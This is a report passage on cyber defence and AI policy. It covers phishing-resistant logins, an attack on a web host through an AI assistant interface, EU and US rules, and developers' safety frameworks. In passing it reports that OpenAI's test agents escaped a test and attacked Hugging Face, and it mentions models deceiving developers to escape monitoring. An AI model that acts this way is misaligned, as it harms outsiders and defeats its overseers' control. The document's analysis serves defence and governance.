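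The hospital has little influence over whether criminals attack it, and it can't patch a scanner whose maker stopped supplying updates. Its best defence is to put the scanner on a separate network, so that an attacker who breaks into the email system still can't reach the scanner. It should also spend more than the cloud company does on preparing to work without computers, because a ward that has practised with paper charts can keep treating patients after an attack while technicians repair the systems.

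The cloud company's speed is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines in hospitals. Trying each update on a small number of machines first takes a few hours and catches many such mistakes, so the company should accept that delay unless attackers are already using the flaw the update fixes.

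Bernardi and colleagues' scheme has a weakness in handling stolen data. A hospital can restore its appointment system from a backup, but it can't make 50,000 patients' records private again after a criminal has copied them. For theft, nearly all the benefit has to come from avoiding and defending.

### Defences that don't depend on the attacker's tools

Many break-ins don't use a software flaw. In the cloud incidents that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in the second half of 2025, attackers got in through identity problems, such as stolen passwords, in 83% of cases, and through software vulnerabilities in 2%. Among Google's own cloud customers, attackers got in through flaws in other companies' software that the customers ran in 44.5% of cases, up from 2.9% six months earlier, and through weak or missing passwords in 27.2%. These figures come from different sets of victims, and neither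 set gives the right percentages for Marlock, but together they show that a company needs to protect both its software and its accounts.

Phishing-resistant sign-in replaces or supplements the password with a passkey or a hardware key. When an employee logs in, the device answers a challenge tied to the real website's address. A fake page has a different address, so the attacker gets nothing usable, however convincing an AI has made the email. The attacker may then phone the help desk, pretend to be the employee and ask for a reset. Mandiant found voice deception of this general kind in 17% of cases. Google Cloud suggests that help desks confirm such requests by video or with a manager. Checking with a manager is better because AI can now imitate faces as well as voices.

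Limited permissions reduce what an intruder can do after getting in. If Marlock's login server had held only an account that could check logins, and no administrator's password, the criminals would have needed another way to reach the contracts. Limiting the permissions of outside services helps in the same way. In 21% of Mandiant's cases, attackers got in through compromised relationships with other companies, often using login tokens that allowed far more than the service needed.

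Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust rule out most memory errors before a program runs. In older languages such as C, a small mistake can let a program read or change memory that it shouldn't, and attackers can often use this to take control. Google began writing new Android code in memory-safe languages, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Old code takes years to replace, though, and no language prevents all errors of logic, such as the one behind the zero-day that Google attributed to AI in May.

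Marlock's computer manager should regularly test the backups by restoring a dispatch schedule from a copy and timing how long it takes. At least one copy should be stored where someone with an administrator's password can't alter it, since intruders sometimes tamper with backups, as the hacktivist GTG-50029 did. Even reliable backups would have been of limited use in Mandiant's cloud cases, where 73% of the attackers were after data and only 3% of incidents involved ransomware.

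### The Mittwald breach

A company can also give attackers a new way in while it is closing old ones. Mittwald, a German firm that hosts websites for web agencies, lets customers connect their AI assistants to its site management platform through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to other software. In November 2026, Mittwald disclosed that an attacker had used a flaw in this connection to compromise 56 customer projects and had gone undetected for eight days (Martin, 2026, *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*). It was unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in open-source software it used.

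The attacker didn't need an AI to exploit the connection, which was just another service that accepted commands from outside. An AI integration needs the same precautions as any other remote login. For example, it could let an assistant read a website's settings by default but require the customer's approval before the assistant changes them. These limits would have to be enforced outside the flawed component, because an attacker who controlled that component could otherwise bypass them.

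Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, said the attacker appeared to have used AI, because the logs showed only seconds between some steps that would have taken a person much longer. But an ordinary script can also carry out prepared steps within seconds, and Mittwald did not immediately answer when Martin asked how it had told AI from a script. The company offered no other evidence. Recovered instructions to a model, or an AI provider's records of the requests, would be far more convincing. So would signs that the attacker had quickly worked out a response to something unexpected, which a simple script can't do.

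According to Mittwald, the attacker first tested the flaw in October, during the rush to install the PHP patches. The timing may have been a coincidence, but it may also have been deliberate, since Meyer described diversionary tactics and a hosting company's staff would have been busy almost entirely with PHP that week.

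## What do laws and company safety policies require?

Most AI laws apply to the companies that develop models, so they would not have required Marlock Haulage to install its patch. Security laws apply to some of the organisations that criminals attack, but probably not to a haulage company.

A rule may apply because of what a model can do, because a company releases it, because someone uses it in a certain way, or because something has gone wrong. A regulator who waits for an incident knows far more about the setting than one who tests a new model, but can prevent less of the harm. This is how the main rules stood in early December 2026:

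| Rule | Status | What triggers it | Whom it binds | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force | High capability in a model offered in the EU; serious incidents | Developers | The model, access to it and its monitoring |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Amount of computing used in training; serious incidents | Developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | What developers disclose |
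| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | In force, but voluntary for developers | Cyber capability in classified tests | Federal agencies | Early access and the repair of software |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Evaluation of an advanced model | Developers | Release of dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | A planned release | Developers | Release, which would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposal | Planned internal use or release; harm to outsiders | Developers | Release, internal use and the pace of development |
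| EU's NIS2 directive | In force through national laws | An organisation's sector and size; significant incidents | Operators of important services | The infrastructure under attack |

### The EU's duties on developers

The AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the developer can contest this. The guideline for counting as a general-purpose model is 10²³ operations, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* explains.

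According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has the duties and must prove compliance by other means.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. This risk covers models that make sophisticated, large-scale attacks much easier to attempt or much more damaging. The assessment must consider the model's tools, how the developer releases it, how easily users can remove its guardrails, and the balance between attackers and defenders, so running ExploitGym alone is not enough. The chapter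 also suggests safeguards outside the model, such as giving vetted users access first.

Under the Code, developers define their own tiers of risk, mainly by capability, and decide in advance what they will accept at each. The Code sets no score at which a model becomes too dangerous, but the Commission can challenge a developer's weak choices.

Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Both periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI took more than a week to recognise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn of an attack. The rules are also harder to apply to unreleased models, because the Act's duties mainly concern models offered on the EU market, and OpenAI's agents were still in a test.

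These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and address catastrophic risks. The state doesn't prescribe the safeguards, but it can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its own framework. This makes a company's commitments close to legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to commit to less.

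The law's definition of catastrophic risk fits recent cyberattacks poorly. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign would not count because people approved the break-ins. The automated attack that Google found in November might meet the oversight condition, but nobody has reported damage near the required scale.

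California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, while New York's similar RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares both laws with a federal draft from June 2026 and notes that the draft, unlike the state laws, doesn't require actual harm for an event to count. This makes the draft better for learning from near misses, but it leaves out cases where models deceive their developers to escape monitoring, which the state laws include. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the state's main claims rested on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance.

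### A voluntary order from Washington

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) directs agencies to create classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. If a developer uses the full 30 days, the defenders among those partners must wait that long for access.

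The order expressly creates no power to license models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but points to the institutions it creates, including a review window before release. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5, which showed that the government can restrict a model without a licensing power and gave developers good reason to take part voluntarily.

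Outsiders can't judge the tests. The White House finished the framework for them by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, since a developer could train a model to fail them, but secrecy about who takes part and when is harder to justify.

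The order's other main measure is a vulnerability clearinghouse, which the Treasury was to form within 30 days with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to keep organisations from scanning for the same flaws, confirm the flaws they find, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. For the two volunteers who maintain Marlock's login product, this could mean fewer duplicate reports and false alarms. But participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse can't make anyone install a patch. The order also tells officials to look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities, although repair is now the bottleneck.

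The order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main American computer-crime law generally applies only to intentional access without permission, so it covers the criminals who attacked Marlock much more clearly than a company whose test agents escaped.

The White House has since added another voluntary arrangement. In September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor could check whether a developer followed its own rules for pausing a dangerous test,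 but the commitments are only "morally binding", so there is nobody to enforce the auditor's findings.

### Three proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

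Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill and sets no binding federal safety standards. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, announced the original in July with Republican sponsors, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues think this would formalise what the administration already does. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to verify safety.

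The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Its sponsors outlined it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Of the three, it is the best suited to accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened before any release.

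Its weakness is that, although emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, most of the other measures would take 18 months. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in May, it would grow about fourteenfold in that time.

Any system of government testing also needs enough testers. Commenting on a similar plan, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI, the federal testing centre, has the capacity to carry it out. It suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The workload seems manageable. If each of the five released a model every two months, and one team needed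 30 days per model, three teams could test all 30 models in a year. Testing every later update would take many more teams.

### Duties on the organisations under attack

The EU's NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, water and digital infrastructure to manage the risks to their networks, whether or not an attacker uses AI. This includes handling vulnerabilities, keeping backups, controlling access and checking the security of their suppliers. Managers must approve these measures and can be personally liable for failures.

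After a significant incident, the organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The most important operators face maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, and many were late.

A hospital with old scanners would usually be covered. Marlock probably wouldn't be, even if it were in the EU, because the road-transport category covers traffic authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems, not ordinary hauliers. But a food wholesaler that depended on Marlock might be covered, and could require prompt patching in its contract with Marlock. Such contracts may be the most practical way for the law to influence a company of Marlock's size.

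Unlike AI laws, rules like these burden thousands of organisations, many of which are short of staff. But they still work when the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, where no duty on a provider can help.

### Where the companies draw the line

Many of these laws build on policies that companies first wrote for themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, 11 other companies have followed, and the policies became a foundation for the Californian, New York and EU rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus around publishing them. The leading developers nevertheless treat cyberattacks quite differently:

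| Company and level | What crosses the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes a bottleneck to larger attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model writes zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or devises new attacks on hardened targets | Safeguards during development as well |
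| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Protection of the weights, and an internal review of safeguards before release |
| Anthropic, policy in force when it released Fable 5 | No cyber threshold | Cyber safeguards set outside the policy |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its thresholds by capability but assesses safeguards by how likely severe harm is in actual deployment. The evidence that a model has reached a threshold need not be conclusive. When OpenAI announced that a coming model might be Critical, it relied on test results and expert assessments, and concluded only that it could not rule out the capability. This is a sensible standard for a dangerous ability. The extra duty during development also matters because an agent can harm outsiders before anyone has decided to release it.

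Google DeepMind's definition depends on expected harm, so a benchmark alone can't show whether a model meets it. Someone also has to estimate how many attackers would use the model and what they would do without it. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests followed by a broader assessment of capabilities and of whether the risk is acceptable. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds lower "tracked" levels in some fields. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, supports adding these levels but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

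Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, and the changes that Anthropic (2026) lists for the next two versions don't add one. Anthropic released Fable 5 under the later of those two versions, a month before *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. Anthropic still restricted Fable's cyber abilities, and it covers cyber offence in a separate framework written to comply with California's law. But the lack of a threshold makes it harder for outsiders to predict when Anthropic would tighten its cyber safeguards.

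Anthropic also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such limits than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. That is fair, but those limits strengthen the case for a law that binds all developers at once.

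None of the companies has a settled way to decide when safeguards are sufficient. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) addresses this question. It is the first report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, on applying company safety policies to a particular kind of risk. Law has begun to make these policies more alike. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four dangers as the EU Code, including cyber offence.

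### Capability or use?

The case for capability thresholds is that a regulator can check them before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI's early limits on GPT-6 Astra are an example, since no regulator could have based them on a record of misuse.

However, a capability test provides little information about the setting in which a model is deployed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would get the same score with their safeguards off, although only Fable 5 is open to the public. A threshold set at the level of the most capable models also doesn't cover weaker ones like those the spies and extortionists used in 2026.

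A rule based on use can depend on permission, which is the main difference between Marlock's hired tester and an intruder. Computer-crime law already works this way, but it is usually enforced after the contracts are gone, and it deters only attackers who expect the police to find them.

The two approaches conflict less if capability determines which developers have to assess their models and the setting determines which safeguards they need. The EU Code works roughly like this. People still disagree about whether a government should be able to block a release because of a test score alone.

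The decision to require a test before release should depend on whether the developer can reverse the release. Regulators can rely more on monitoring and incident reports for a hosted model, because the provider can still tighten its safeguards. The case for a binding test is much stronger for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, even though a hosted model may score higher. Such a test would still be hard to enforce against a developer in another country.

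### Who answers for the harm?

The criminals who broke into Marlock are responsible for the attack, but Marlock may never find them or recover any money. Its lawyers would then look at the companies that could have prevented the break-in. The model's developer chose what the model would refuse, and the host could have noticed the misuse. If the criminals used a stolen key, the customer who left it in a public file made that possible. Marlock had also left a patch uninstalled for three weeks.

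One way to divide the cost comes from negligence law. In a well-known American formulation, a party should take a precaution if

cost of the precaution < fall in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose a break-in would cost Marlock £1 million, and prompt patching costs £10,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a break-in from 5% to 2%. Patching prevents £30,000 of expected harm a year, so Marlock should do it. Suppose also that better monitoring by the model's host would cost £2,000 for each potential victim and prevent £10,000 of expected harm. The host should do that too. Each would have less reason to take its precaution if the other always had to pay for break-ins. It works better to hold each liable for the precautions it unreasonably failed to take.

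Current law does this only in part. The EU's new rules on defective products, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate only individuals, not companies such as Marlock. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help Hugging Face but apparently not Marlock, whose attackers acted deliberately. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harm as the way to give a developer's other duties consequences, but notes that the plan it reviewed states this only as a principle. It would be harder to turn that principle into a workable standard.

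Responsibility is clearest in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI developed the models, hosted them and ran the test. It is much less clear with an open-weight model, because the developer has no control after the download. But the developer did decide to publish the weights, so a court would have to consider what it knew then about the model's abilities and what attackers could already get elsewhere.

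Proof may be the greatest obstacle. Marlock's investigators might not be able to tell which model the criminals used, or whether they used one at all. A host that keeps detailed records could provide the evidence against itself, while one that keeps few could escape liability. A liability law would therefore discourage the monitoring that catches attackers unless it required hosts to keep certain records or gave some legal credit to those that did.

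Even a successful claim would come after the damage. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes combining duties on developers with public investment in making society more resilient to cyberattacks. It would make little sense for Marlock to sue the volunteers who maintain the login product, but this public money could pay them.
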